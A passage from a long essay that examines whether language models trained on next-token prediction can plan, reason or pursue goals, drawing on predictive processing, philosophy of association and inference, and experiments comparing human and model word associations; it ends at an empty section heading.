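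The explanation by situations also accounts for a mistake Jim makes one Saturday. He takes the same freeway to visit his friend Bob and finds himself turning onto the street where he works. He realizes he was on autopilot and makes a U-turn. The writer concludes that making and following a plan is something people do when the situation calls for it, and sees no reason why a language model couldn't learn to do the same.

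Jim's wrong turn is good evidence that habit can run without a goal, but his U-turn is harder to explain by habit. He drives down that street every workday, and it is wrong this time only because he is going to Bob's. If we count his destination as part of the situation, prediction again fits everything he does, but the explanation now includes a goal that persists and that Jim compares with where he is.

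### How a brain might work by prediction

Alexander's parallel rests on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce prediction error, the difference between what it predicted and what it received. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (Rao, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) explains a standard version of the theory, which Rajesh Rao helped to develop. Higher areas of the cortex send predictions to lower areas, which send errors back. The brain uses the errors straight away to revise its estimate of what is out there, and more slowly to change its connections so that it predicts better in future.

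An error's effect depends on precision, the inverse of variance, which measures how reliable the brain takes a signal or an expectation to be. In the simplest case, if the brain expects $\mu$ with precision $\pi_\mu$ and receives a signal $s$ with precision $\pi_s$, the new estimate is

$$\mu' = \mu + \frac{\pi_s}{\pi_s + \pi_\mu}(s - \mu).$$

Suppose someone expects bathwater to be 40 degrees, but the signal from their hand indicates 34. If the signal is three times as precise as the expectation, their estimate falls to 35.5. If the expectation is nine times as precise as the signal, it falls only to 39.4.

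Rao and colleagues call next-token training a form of predictive coding. The parallel with the brain is close for slow learning, since both use errors to adjust connections. It is looser for moment-to-moment thinking, because a model in use normally receives no such error signal and adds its own output to its input regardless of its quality.

There is reasonable evidence that brains make predictions. Rao and colleagues cite neurons in the visual and auditory cortex that encode predictions or prediction errors. Language models also predict human brain responses to language, and *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that even a GPT-2 trained on only 100 million words, about a decade of a child's input, does so. But it also cites Antonello and Huth's warning that the features that match the brain may be a by-product of next-word training, so the match needn't mean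 that the brain uses predictive coding.

Active inference extends the theory to action. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a brain that predicts a raised finger. Because the finger is still down, the prediction produces an error, which the brain removes by raising the finger. A goal is then an expectation that the organism acts to fulfil. In the bath, a very precise expectation of 40 degrees would hardly change, so the bather would reduce the error by turning on the hot tap.

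Active inference is a stronger claim than Alexander needs, and it is hard to reconcile with his levels. He places prediction in the learning rule and ordinary thinking on a level below it. If active inference is right, people also predict when they pursue a goal, so prediction describes their thinking as well as their training.

### The dark-room objection

If organisms only try to reduce prediction error, they should find a dark, silent room and stay there. Thornton, Friston and Clark debated this in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012), written as a conversation between a theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. Karl Friston, the main author of active inference, replies as the physicist that surprise depends on what the animal expects. The surprise of a sensory state $s$ to an animal with model $m$ is

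$$-\log p(s \mid m).$$

If a cave animal gives a day in a dark room a probability of 0.99, its surprise at that day is 0.01. A person who gives the same day a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6, although the room is equally dull for both. People leave because evolution and learning have led them to expect something else.

Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), point out that bodily needs alone don't explain why anyone would leave a dark room. Hunger there is very predictable, since it gets worse until you die. They grant that an expectation of not staying in dark rooms would explain leaving, but worry that this kind of answer can explain anything, such as that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still. They also ask why a thirsty person who predicts drinking should go and find water, when revising the prediction would remove the error with less effort.

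*Controlled Optimism* (Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, 2020) argues that an expectation can work as a goal if it has high precision, meaning enough weight to persist when the evidence contradicts it. The expectation of adequate blood sugar is innate and very precise, so it survives a famine and keeps the animal looking for food. Someone on hunger strike has temporarily given a political expectation more precision than the signals from their stomach. A child who thinks of herself as brilliant at mathematics, and finds that she isn't, may revise the expectation, which then stops working as a goal.

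In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone imagine a dark room where a drip and a thermostat meet every bodily need. People would presumably still leave. They also describe someone who expects to drink too much on a night out, and so brings less cash and asks friends to keep watch. This person is confident in the prediction but is trying to make it false.

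The drinker seems to me the harder case for active inference. A defender can propose a more precise expectation of staying sober, but our only evidence of its precision is that the person acted on it. Built-in expectations can explain why people don't stay in the dark room, but only by building in goals. This shows how a predictor could pursue goals it already has, not how prediction gives rise to them.

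### Text that others wrote

An animal has goals from the start. Pezzulo and colleagues describe a brain that regulates energy and temperature, anticipates what the body will need, and judges actions by whether they will help meet those needs. The animal's actions also affect what it experiences. A base model, by contrast, learns from text that people wrote and developers selected. During training the next token is already fixed, so the model can reduce its error only by changing its predictions. The dark-room problem doesn't arise for the model because it doesn't choose what to read.

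*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) compares this training to hearing only other people's conversations, with the speakers and the year changing every few minutes. A listener could learn a great deal about how people pursue goals, but none of the goals would be the listener's own. Kulveit and colleagues nevertheless regard the difference between models and animals as one of degree, because a model's output affects the world and some of the effects end up in the text that trains later models. They found that models lacked a quick route from their actions back to their input.

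Tools now let a model act and see the results while it is in use. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes GeneGPT, which lets a language model query genetic databases and read the results before it continues. GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a genetics benchmark, where models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. A predictor can therefore be given the ability to act. But a database result isn't good or bad for the model the way food is for an animal, and the goal of the search still comes from a user or from reward training.

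Pezzulo and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which of these differences are essential. Bodily needs help explain why an animal has goals at all, but they seem less important for keeping to a goal that somebody else supplies. Ach's participants had no bodily need to add 6 and 2 and did so because they had taken on the task.

### Whether prediction produces goal-directed thought

Alexander's essay argues only that "it's just a next-token predictor" can't settle whether models are as intelligent as people. As a reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out in the comments, it doesn't argue that they are. The phrase also can't settle whether models have goals, because a process that can produce planners doesn't always produce them. Evolution produced monks, but it also produced *C. elegans*, a worm with fewer than 400 neurons. Pezzulo and colleagues report that most of the variation in the worm's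 neural activity reflects a largely built-in system for sequencing movements.

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives a reason to expect prediction to produce goal-directed thought. A system that predicts a complicated world would probably need parts that direct its attention to what matters for the prediction. This is plausible, but directing attention in this way serves the goal of accurate prediction. The model would have to take a different goal, such as planning a dinner for twelve, from the text.

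A goal taken from the text could be enough for goal-directed thought. To continue a cook's notes accurately, a model may have to keep track of the twelve guests and reject steps that don't feed them. Its steps would then serve the cook's goal, and that is goal-directed thought even if the goal isn't the model's own. But the model might instead rely on a shortcut, such as the number of loaves that dinner parties usually need, in which case it has not used the goal.

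## The view that language models think only by association

The philosophers Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue in *How LLMs Might Think* that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association and never by reasoning. A model that plans dinner for twelve by recalling how many loaves dinner parties usually need, for example, would be moving from one thought to another by association. This matters for correcting mistakes, because a purely associative thinker doesn't respond to reasons. Finding that a bat and ball would cost $2.50, more than the total given in a puzzle, is a reason to lower the price of the ball, but such a thinker wouldn't lower it for that reason.

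### Whether a thinker has to be rational

Their paper responds to Stoljar and Zhang (2024), who argue in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think* that language models don't think at all. Stoljar and Zhang hold that if a language model thinks, it is rational, and also that if it thinks, it is not rational. Both claims can be true only if it doesn't think. By "rational" they mean that most of the model's inferences are correct, so that its premises entail its conclusions or at least support them.

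They think a model would fail this standard because its premises all concern patterns of words. Even if it concluded that Paris is in France, it would be relying on how the words "Paris" and "France" occur in text, which in their view doesn't support a claim about a city. To argue that a thinker must be rational, they ask us to imagine someone who never responds correctly to evidence. They say it would be better to conclude that this person is not a thinker at all than a hopelessly irrational one.

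Gottlieb and colleagues reply that a bad inference is still an inference. Suppose a student knows that rain makes the ground wet, sees wet ground and concludes that it has rained. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a sprinkler could have wet the ground, but a teacher would still say that the student had reasoned, though badly. They find that this holds under several theories of inference. If inferring means taking the premises to support the conclusion, people can be mistaken about the support. If it means following a rule built into the mind, the rule can be a bad one.

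This answer works for a single mistake, but it seems to me less convincing against the extreme case that Stoljar and Zhang describe. The teacher recognises the bad step as an inference partly because the student gets other steps right. If someone never got a step right, it would be unclear why any of their steps counted as inferences. Gottlieb and colleagues have another answer that doesn't depend on bad inferences. When "salt" makes someone think of pepper, they have a thought without being right or wrong to have it. A mind that worked only this way would think without being rational or irrational.

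### Associative and inferential transitions

A transition from one thought to another is associative if the first thought activates the second through a stored link, with no rule or further thought in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* gives the example of someone who goes from "this coffee shop is cold" to "Russia should annex Idaho", perhaps because they associate Idaho with cold.

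Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Non-Inferential Transitions*, define an inferential transition as one that follows a rule about the form of the thoughts, whatever their subject. One such rule is

$$F(x), \quad \text{if } F(x) \text{ then } G(x) \quad \Rightarrow \quad G(x).$$

The rule of modus ponens leads from "the weather is bad" and "if the weather is bad, the game is cancelled" to "the game is cancelled". It also leads from "the apple is wax" and "if the apple is wax, it is inedible" to "the apple is inedible", because the premises have the same form. Association ignores form, so "that is not a brown cow" sets off the associations of "brown" and "cow" despite the "not". Association doesn't preserve truth either. The thought of salt may lead to the thought of pepper, but there can be salt on a table without pepper.

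The same two thoughts can be connected by association or by reasoning. Someone who draws a conclusion often enough may come to associate it with the premises and stop reasoning from them to it. This may have happened to the participants in Ach's experiments who found, after some practice, that the sum of two digits simply came to mind. So we can't tell from the two thoughts alone whether the transition between them is associative.

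The fact that language models are neural networks doesn't settle whether they think only by association. A neural network consists of weighted connections, and in that sense everything it does is associative. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, many people who think the brain is such a network also think that it runs logical rules. Gottlieb and colleagues make a claim about how one thought leads to another, and that claim could be false of a neural network.

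They also don't accept that a model makes inferences just because it can play chess or write code. An ability may involve inferences that the person or model that has it doesn't make. For example, the visual system has to infer how far away things are, but we don't say that a person makes an inference whenever they see a chair. The comparison is fair for a model's hidden steps, but it seems to me weaker when the model writes out each step and uses it in the next.

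### The lutefisk test

Suppose someone gets sick after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian dish of dried fish soaked in lye, and from then on the smell makes them feel ill. It still does after they learn that somebody had poisoned the dish and the fish was not to blame. Offering them money to stop associating the smell with sickness wouldn't help either.

Psychologists recognise two ways to weaken an association. In extinction, one thing repeatedly appears without the other. A dog that salivates at a bell because the bell used to come with food will stop if the bell keeps ringing without food. Counterconditioning attaches the opposite value to something. A dog that enjoys leaving the yard will stop trying to leave if its collar shocks it each time.

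Gottlieb and colleagues turn this into a test. If extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a transition, and reasons can't, the transition is probably associative. The word "directly" excludes interventions such as brain surgery, which could disrupt any kind of thinking. The test comes from earlier work by Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who say it can help detect association but warn that it doesn't explain what association is.

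The test has given some unexpected results when applied to people. Social psychologists long assumed that implicit attitudes, the quick evaluations that people may not report when asked, were associations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments in which people read about a man who broke into a building and appeared to ransack it. When they then learned that he was saving people from a fire, their implicit attitude to him changed immediately from negative to positive. A purely associative attitude should have taken many rounds of conditioning to change, which suggests that this one was not purely associative.

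### Four ways of changing a model

Gottlieb and colleagues apply the test to language models by considering four ways to change what a model does. One is to continue its original training. They imagine a model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", the linguist Noam Chomsky's famous example of grammatical nonsense. Given "sleep", the model produces "furiously". Developers then train it on all of Wikipedia, where "furiously" rarely follows "sleep". The probability of "furiously" falls gradually until the model produces "peacefully" instead. Gottlieb and colleagues regard this as extinction, because "sleep" repeatedly appears without "furiously" in the new training text.

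Another way is fine-tuning, a form of post-training. A model that has learned from internet forums might answer users with "that's a stupid question". Human raters give this answer low scores, and training adjusts the model until it stops responding that way. Gottlieb and colleagues call this counterconditioning, with the low score in the role of the shock. Their comparison relies only on the score discouraging the behaviour and doesn't assume that the model feels anything.

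Users can also change sampling settings such as the temperature. At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it more often takes less probable ones. At a higher temperature, a model asked where Paris is might say "France, which is in Europe" instead of "France". Changing these settings is neither conditioning nor giving a reason, and Gottlieb and colleagues set it aside because it doesn't act on any particular transition. They compare it to an electrode that makes someone think of food whenever they try to solve an equation. We couldn't learn from the electrode's effect how that person solved equations before.

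The last way is to talk to the model, and the argument depends on it. Training can resemble conditioning without the model being purely associative, because conditioning can also change how someone reasons. A teacher who marks down every bad inference from wet ground to rain will gradually change the student's habits, but the student was reasoning all along. Alexander's distinction between how a system learned and how it thinks applies here too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes networks that, after slow training on many related tasks, can quickly learn a new task of the same kind. To show that models only associate, Gottlieb and colleagues have to show that reasons don't change the models' transitions.

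### Giving a model reasons

Models seem to respond to reasons in conversation. If a model says that Baltimore is the capital of Texas, it may well correct itself when a user points out that Baltimore isn't in Texas. Gottlieb and colleagues also discuss a prompt that pairs 1 with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, then asks what goes with 4. The model answers 9, apparently because it has found the rule $y = 2x + 1$. If the prompt had paired 1 with 2, 2 with 4 and 3 with 6, the right answer would have been 8, so a fixed link from 4 to one answer isn't enough to get both prompts right. They grant that this doesn't look much like associative learning.

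Their reply is that a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed during a conversation. The argument runs as follows.

1. A reason changes someone's thinking rationally only if they act on it, and they can't act on it unless they believe it.
2. Beliefs are standing states, which a language model would have to store in its weights.
3. Conversation doesn't change the weights.
4. So a model doesn't come to believe what a user tells it, and the user hasn't changed its thinking by giving it a reason.

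The first premise rests on the difference between a good reason and the reason someone acts on. Health is a good reason to eat vegetables, but a child who eats them only to please their parents isn't acting on that reason. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that on all the main philosophical accounts, acting on a reason requires believing it.

The second premise seems to me the weak point, because it would also deny reasoning to people. Suppose a cook hears that the bakery shuts at six, works out that they must leave by half past five, and has forgotten both times by the next morning. They held the closing time only in working memory, which keeps a small amount of information available for a short time, but they clearly reasoned from it. People with severe amnesia may be unable to form lasting memories of what they are told, yet they can still follow a conversation and draw conclusions from it.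 A model's nearest equivalent to working memory is its context, together with the activations it computes from that context, and these change with every message.

Gottlieb and colleagues could reply that the cook did briefly believe that the bakery shut at six. That is reasonable, and their definition of thoughts includes judgements a person is making at the moment as well as standing beliefs. But if a belief can be that brief, the fact that a model's weights are fixed no longer shows that it has no beliefs. Gottlieb and colleagues would have to explain what the cook's brief belief has that the model's activations lack.

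Reasoning also probably doesn't always require belief. Someone working on the bat-and-ball problem can suppose that the ball costs 25 cents, infer that the bat and ball together would cost $2.50, and reject the supposition without ever believing it.

The lutefisk example doesn't require a lasting change either. The smell causes nausea even while the person is thinking about the poison. If a model stops naming Baltimore for as long as the correction is in its context, its behavior already differs from the nausea. The mistake may return in a new conversation, but people also repeat mistakes when they forget a correction. Besides, on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, the rules of inference are part of the mind's architecture and stay the same while the premises change, so we might expect to find them in a model's fixed weights.

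Gottlieb and colleagues also consider a less demanding idea, that reasons could work by directing a model's attention. In response, they cite the philosopher Susanna Siegel's view that we can judge attention as rational or irrational only when the conclusion of an inference controls it, as when a recruiter overlooks parts of a CV because of a conclusion drawn from prejudice. To apply this to a model, we would first have to know whether it makes inferences. That seems right, but it leaves open whether models respond to reasons. The test requires that they don't, and conversation can't show this if it can't tell us whether they do.

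None of this shows that models respond to reasons. A model might drop Baltimore just because corrections in its training text usually came before a different answer. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, notes that a model repeatedly told it is wrong will often switch back and forth between incompatible views. A model that gave up its right answers as easily as its wrong ones would be responding to pressure rather than to reasons. Buckner is describing models trained only on text, such as GPT-3, and says the description may not fit later ones.

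A better test would keep the words almost the same and change the logic. A user could say "It isn't true that Baltimore isn't in Texas", or make an irrelevant remark in the same confident tone as a real correction. Since association ignores logical form, a purely associative thinker should respond to these much as it would to a real correction. The evidence on whether networks are sensitive to form is mixed. Gottlieb and colleagues cite research suggesting that transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, have a limited ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2023 study in which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks that interpreted such combinations correctly, much as people do.

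### Inference as a refined form of association

Buckner rejects the sharp division between association and inference on which the test depends. In his view, the simplest inferences are judgements of similarity, which develop from association. He gives the example of lions in the Selous Game Reserve. Lions usually leave giraffes alone because a giraffe's kick can crush a skull, but these lions have learned that giraffes get stuck in sandy riverbeds. A lioness who sees a giraffe on sand recognises the similarity to earlier successful hunts, and attacks. She has learned this by association, but she can treat the same animal as dangerous in one place and as prey in another.

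Buckner wants a theory that allows for inference in animals and in infants who can't yet speak. Kever (2017), in *Do animals think rationally?*, reports another of Buckner's examples, the elephants of Amboseli National Park in Kenya. They distinguish Maasai men, who sometimes kill elephants, from Kamba men and from women and children, who are not a threat. Buckner also argues that some animals choose between options using an internal signal of how confident they are that each one suits their goal. If so, a simple form of monitoring doesn't require language.

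If Buckner is right, a model could think only by association and still make inferences. Gottlieb and colleagues respond that the boundary needn't be perfectly sharp, provided that every direct way of changing a model is a form of conditioning. But this is hard to reconcile with their own use of the lioness example. To defend the claim that bad inferences are inferences, they imagine that the sand is slightly too shallow, so the lioness attacks and the giraffe kicks her in the head. They call her decision a bad inference, at least on Buckner's theory.

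I think their own test would classify it as association. Kicks would discourage her from hunting giraffes on sand, which is counterconditioning, and nobody can explain to her that the sand is too shallow. Anyone who thinks she made an inference should therefore doubt that the test can identify inference in animals without language. The test's proponents could perhaps count what she sees as a reason. If she noticed the giraffe stepping freely and called off the attack, the sight would have worked much like a reason. But a correction in a model's context might then count as a reason too.

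### What talking to itself could give a model

Buckner doesn't conclude that a language model is an agent. A model trained only on text blends the words of a great many people with different knowledge and opinions into what Buckner calls an "agent smoothie". The model may reply angrily to an insult, but no anger remains if the user deletes the insult from the prompt. It also lacks memories that carry over between conversations, long-term goals, and the ability to keep a many-step plan stable.

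He proposes using the model as the inner speech of a larger system. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky observed that young children talk themselves through difficult tasks, and argued that this speech gradually becomes silent and continues to help them think. A child learning to tie their shoes may recite a rhyme about rabbit ears, which helps them remember the order of the steps and keep their attention on the laces. Adults who have to repeat sentences find it harder to get their bearings by combining the shape of a room with other cues, which suggests that inner speech normally helps with this.

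Buckner describes a robot system called Inner Monologue, which Google researchers built in 2022. Other components described the scene and reported whether each action had worked, and the system added this text to the language model's prompt. When told to put coloured blocks into bowls of a different colour, the system listed which block should go where and moved them one at a time. When a block was too heavy to lift and the researchers hinted at the reason, the system proposed finding a lighter one.

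In Tree of Thoughts (2023), a language model proposes several possible next steps, and a search procedure explores the more promising ones. One task was to make 24 from four numbers using arithmetic. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). GPT-4 solved 7.3 per cent of such puzzles by itself and 74 per cent with the search. The improvement shows how much a model can gain from considering alternatives before it answers. But the search procedure controlled part of the process, so the result is evidence about the whole system, not the language model alone.

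Language models may not always need meaningful words to benefit from writing before they answer. Buckner cites experiments by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, who trained models to write meaningless dots before answering. The models reached between 94 and 100 per cent accuracy on two artificial tasks that they couldn't solve without the dots, probably because each dot let the model do more computation. Inner speech isn't essential for people either. Some report having almost none, and they do worse at judging rhymes and remembering words, but apparently not much worse at switching between tasks.

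Systems of this kind also weaken the argument from fixed weights. Voyager, which uses GPT-4 to play the computer game Minecraft, keeps a library of small programs that have worked and later combines them in new plans. What it has learned lasts from one task to the next, although it is not stored in GPT-4's weights. If the thinker is the whole system, as Buckner suggests, its standing beliefs need not all be in the language model's weights.

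## How human and model association compare

Human mind-wandering seems to be only partly unguided, according to psychologists' recordings of streams of thought, which are now numerous enough to test the question. Comparing a language model to a wandering mind assumes that nothing guides the wandering.

In 2016 Kalina Christoff and colleagues proposed the dynamic framework, in which two kinds of constraint limit where a train of thought can go. Deliberate constraints come from cognitive control, as when someone planning a dinner forces their attention back to the guest list. Automatic constraints need no effort, so someone worried about a debt may keep coming back to it however hard they try to think of something else.

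The framework predicts that goal-directed thoughts vary less in meaning than wandering ones. To test this, researchers used reports from 46 people who received text messages up to six times a day for a week. Each time, people described what they had just been thinking and said whether it concerned what they were doing. A program represented the meaning of each phrase as a list of numbers and measured the distance between consecutive phrases. The average distance was 0.72 when people were off task and 0.68 when they were on task. A randomly chosen off-task distance was larger than a randomly chosen on-task one about 64 per cent of the time. The same comparison between ordinary dreams and lucid dreams, in which people know that they are dreaming and often have some control, gave 51 per cent, where chance would give 50.

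A task therefore narrows a stream of thought, but only modestly, and this measure misses much of what makes thought goal-directed. It would count the useful thought of moving the car for the dinner guests as wandering, and would rate someone as focused for going over the same debt for an hour. A goal that keeps returning to mind, as Hobbes described, would also narrow the stream, so we can't tell from the result whether a controller is at work.

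People also seem to plan while their minds wander. *Beyond Memory* cites studies in which thoughts that drifted to the future involved more inner speech and more structured sequences, and depended on working memory. But it notes that most studies counted any thought about a future goal as planning, without checking whether each step served the goal. Its more persuasive example is someone who finds themselves rehearsing how to ask for a raise. They never decided to do this, yet they have to keep the imagined conversation going, with each line answering the one before.

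Junker (2025), in *How We Think*, argues that mind-wandering is an actively guided form of learning, because some mechanisms still monitor, evaluate and regulate thoughts during it. Wandering lets people explore other goals, but too much of it can unsettle the intentions that long-term plans depend on. For example, a cook who reconsiders the menu whenever their mind wanders may never buy the ingredients. If Junker is right, mind-wandering isn't an example of human thought without a controller.

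The word-association experiment cannot show how human association works without a goal, because participants follow an instruction for the whole session. Their answers show what comes to mind by association while a person is keeping to a task.

### Knowing a rule without following it

Control is easier to see when it fails. In the 1990s the psychologist John Duncan and colleagues showed people pairs of letters and digits, side by side, and asked them to read out only the letters on one side. Near the end of each series, a plus sign meant they should now watch the right side, and a minus sign the left. Some people carried on as if no sign had appeared, although they could explain what it meant. Duncan called this goal neglect. It was common in people with damage to the frontal lobes and also occurred in healthy people, mainly those who scored low on tests of reasoning with new problems.

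These people could state the rule they failed to follow, so forgetting it can't explain goal neglect. This matters for language models, whose context keeps the goal available throughout, because it shows that having a goal available isn't enough to make it guide behaviour. However, it doesn't show that a separate controller is needed. An associationist could reply that the rule was connected too weakly to the sign, so people kept watching the same side out of habit.

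Injury to the frontal lobes can also disrupt control in everyday life. Nautilus' *How to Think About Thinking* (2026), an interview with the neuroscientist Adrian Owen, describes Max, a retired American football player who had suffered dozens of blows to the head. He began gambling compulsively, drinking heavily and getting into fights. Much of his brain looked normal, but communication between his frontal lobes and the rest of his brain had broken down. Owen defines an executive function as one that controls other processes. Someone who gets punched can't help feeling a surge of emotion, for example, but can choose to walk away. Max's case fits this idea but is weaker evidence than Duncan's experiments, because drinking or the end of his career could also have affected his behaviour.

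### One-word answers

Researchers can compare people and models most directly on single words. In *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms*, Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2024) gave three models the cue words from the largest set of human English association norms. They then linked the models' answers to the cues in a network. Simulating the spread of activation through this network predicted how quickly people recognise words, so the models' associations capture something real about human vocabulary.

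Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026) used 490 of these cues in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*. They gave each cue 100 times to each of three models, to match the roughly 100 people who had answered it. Both people and models tended to answer rare words with more common ones and abstract words with more concrete ones, but the models gave far fewer different answers.

| Who answered | Different first answers per cue, on average | Different first answers to "beach" | Share answering "sand" to "beach" |
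|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38.4 | 30 | 47% |
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 14.5 | 17 | 49% |
| Llama (8 billion) | 6.8 | 4 | 31% |
| Qwen (32 billion) | 1.4 | 1 | 100% |

These figures are for a temperature of 1, which samples from the model's own probabilities. Raising the temperature to 2 brought Mistral up to 33.8 different answers per cue, close to the human figure, but made its answers less typical of people. On a scale of how popular an answer was among people, Mistral fell from 1.50 to 0.63, while people scored 1.67. No setting matched people on both variety and typicality.

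The comparison is a little unfair, because it sets 100 people with different lives against one model asked 100 times. Galton, a single person, often repeated himself when he went through his own list four times. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that Qwen behaves like a single, very typical person. Developers had also post-trained all three models to follow instructions, which may have narrowed their answers. The experiment included no base models, so we can't tell from it how much of the difference comes from next-token prediction.

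People and models also give different kinds of answers. *The truth is no diaper* (Vintar and Javoršek, 2025) compared people with three models on 40 emotional words in Slovene. One person answered "truth" with "no diaper", and another answered "death" with "rainy meadow", perhaps because of a memory. The models mostly gave words close in meaning to the cue and almost never gave opposites, which people often give. The models' answers overlapped with human answers by 14 to 23 per cent, while the overlap between people rarely exceeds 40 per cent. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) likewise found that human and model association networks in English shared fewer than half their words.

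### Chains of words and lists of animals

Chains of words resemble a train of thought more closely than single answers do. In *Deep Associations, High Creativity*, Qiu and Hu (2025) had models produce chains of 20 words and measured how far apart in meaning the words were. They compared these with chains from American adults and professional actors in an earlier study. Leading models did about as well as the average adult, while the actors' chains ranged more widely in meaning. Human scores varied much more than the models' did, running from 0.35 to 0.85 compared with 0.69 to 0.83.

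In both people and models, the words became more abstract as the chain went on. The models also matched people's average distance between words, but people used more kinds of link, including links between words that sound alike. The actors used the most unusual links.

Naming members of a category is closer to goal-directed thought, because it adds a rule and a reason to keep going. *Emerging Human-like Strategies for Semantic Memory Foraging in Large Language Models* (Lacosse, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) compared lists of animals from people and from Llama models of four sizes. The people had named as many animals as they could in three minutes. Each model was given the first animal from each human list and asked to continue without repeating itself. After lists with invalid answers were removed, 681 of the 699 human lists and 2,285 model lists remained.

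People tend to name animals in clusters, such as several pets followed by several farm animals. The models did too, and they moved between categories in much the same pattern (the two sets of transition probabilities had a correlation of 0.70). But people switched category on 55 per cent of steps and the models on 40 per cent, so the models named more animals from each cluster before moving on.

A theory of how animals look for food may explain when people switch categories. An animal should leave a berry bush once the bush yields less per minute than the whole area does on average, counting the time spent walking between bushes. Similarly, someone who names one animal every four seconds on average, including pauses to think of new categories, should give up on pets when the next pet would take longer than four seconds to find. People tend to switch when retrieval slows, and they pause longer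 between clusters than within them. They might follow this rule through a simple kind of monitoring, noticing that they are slowing down and trying something else.

A language model doesn't have the same reason to switch. It takes about as long to produce a token from a nearly exhausted category as from a fresh one. Its context also contains every animal it has already named, while a person has to remember them. Either difference could explain why models switch less, though Lacosse and colleagues didn't test this.

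The researchers also examined the largest model's internal computations as it processed the human lists. In the later stages of computation, when the next animal came from the same category, the model gave animals in that category an average probability of 0.0035 and animals in other categories 0.0005. When the person was about to switch categories, the average fell to 0.0008 for the current category and rose only to 0.0007 for the others. This looks more like a category running out than like something steering the model to a new one. However, the researchers only observed these probabilities and didn't edit the model's activations to test what causes a switch.

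### Why models stay on topic

Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez (2025), in *Dynamics of Spontaneous Topic Changes in Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention*, offer a mathematical reason why models rarely change topic spontaneously. Their argument concerns attention, which a transformer uses to weigh earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. They studied a simplified model that has a single attention layer and always chooses its next token from those already in the input.

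Suppose token $k$ occurs $n_k$ times and the model gives each occurrence a weight $a_k$. The token's score is then $n_k a_k$, and the highest score wins. Let $i$ be a token with high priority for the current topic and $j$ one with lower priority, so that $a_i > a_j$. Then $j$ can win only if

$$n_j a_j > n_i a_i, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \frac{n_j}{n_i} > \frac{a_i}{a_j} > 1.$$

If the topic is dinner and "rice" has three times the weight of "farm", then "farm" has to occur more than three times as often as "rice" to win. Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez proved that training the model on a second topic can turn a difference in weight into a tie but can't reverse it.

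Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez's result about longer inputs follows from the same counting. Suppose each word of the input has a 30 per cent chance of being "rice" and a 20 per cent chance of being "farm". In an input of 10 words, "farm" outnumbers "rice" about one time in four. In 100 words, this happens about 7 per cent of the time, and in 1,000 words almost never. So the longer the model stays on a topic, the less likely it is to leave. People, they say, are more likely to change the subject as a conversation goes on.

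To check whether the result extends to large models, researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two other models the opening words of 100 scientific abstracts to continue. Each model continued each abstract twice, once with excerpts from the same paper and once with excerpts from an unrelated paper added. The two continuations became more alike as the opening grew from 10 words to 150, so the unrelated paper had less influence when the opening was longer.

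This is good evidence that models resist distraction, but weaker evidence about their spontaneity. A person asked to continue a scientific abstract would also stay on topic, and the experiment included no people for comparison. The researchers also set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the chance variation that could start a new train of thought. Their example of human spontaneity is the opening of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, where a man facing a firing squad remembers the day he discovered ice, but Gabriel García Márquez presumably planned that jump rather than making it spontaneously.

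Even if models wander less than people, this wouldn't show that they have better control. Goal-directed thinkers sometimes need to change the subject, as when a cook choosing a dessert remembers that the oven is still off. The mathematical result explains how a model could stay on topic without any monitoring.

### Guessing the next token

People have also been tested on the task that language models train on. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess the next token of ordinary web text, showing them the right answer after each guess. They were right on 29 per cent of 18,530 guesses, compared with 56 per cent for GPT-3. Even a model with 125 million parameters, tiny for the time, beat every participant.

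Practice didn't seem to help. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26 and 32 per cent. Unfamiliar tokens explain part of the gap between people and models, which narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole words. In a second experiment, which asked how likely one token was compared with another, people again did worse than small models. But the scoring system confused some participants, so the guessing game is better evidence.

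The same people could write more coherently than the models that beat them at next-token prediction. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs to find only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to estimate how likely every continuation is. A cook can continue "For dinner we are having" by naming one dish that suits the guests. The cook would need to know how often people write "pasta", "guests" or "a" to predict how a stranger on the internet would continue it.

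People therefore don't write well because they are good at predicting tokens. It is harder to conclude that the brain doesn't predict, because people made these guesses consciously and the brain could make predictions they can't report. It might also predict meanings or sounds rather than tokens, or be good at predicting its own next thought but bad at predicting a stranger's. The experiment is evidence against the literal claim that people are next-token predictors, but it doesn't rule out these looser versions.

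### Language and reasoning in the brain

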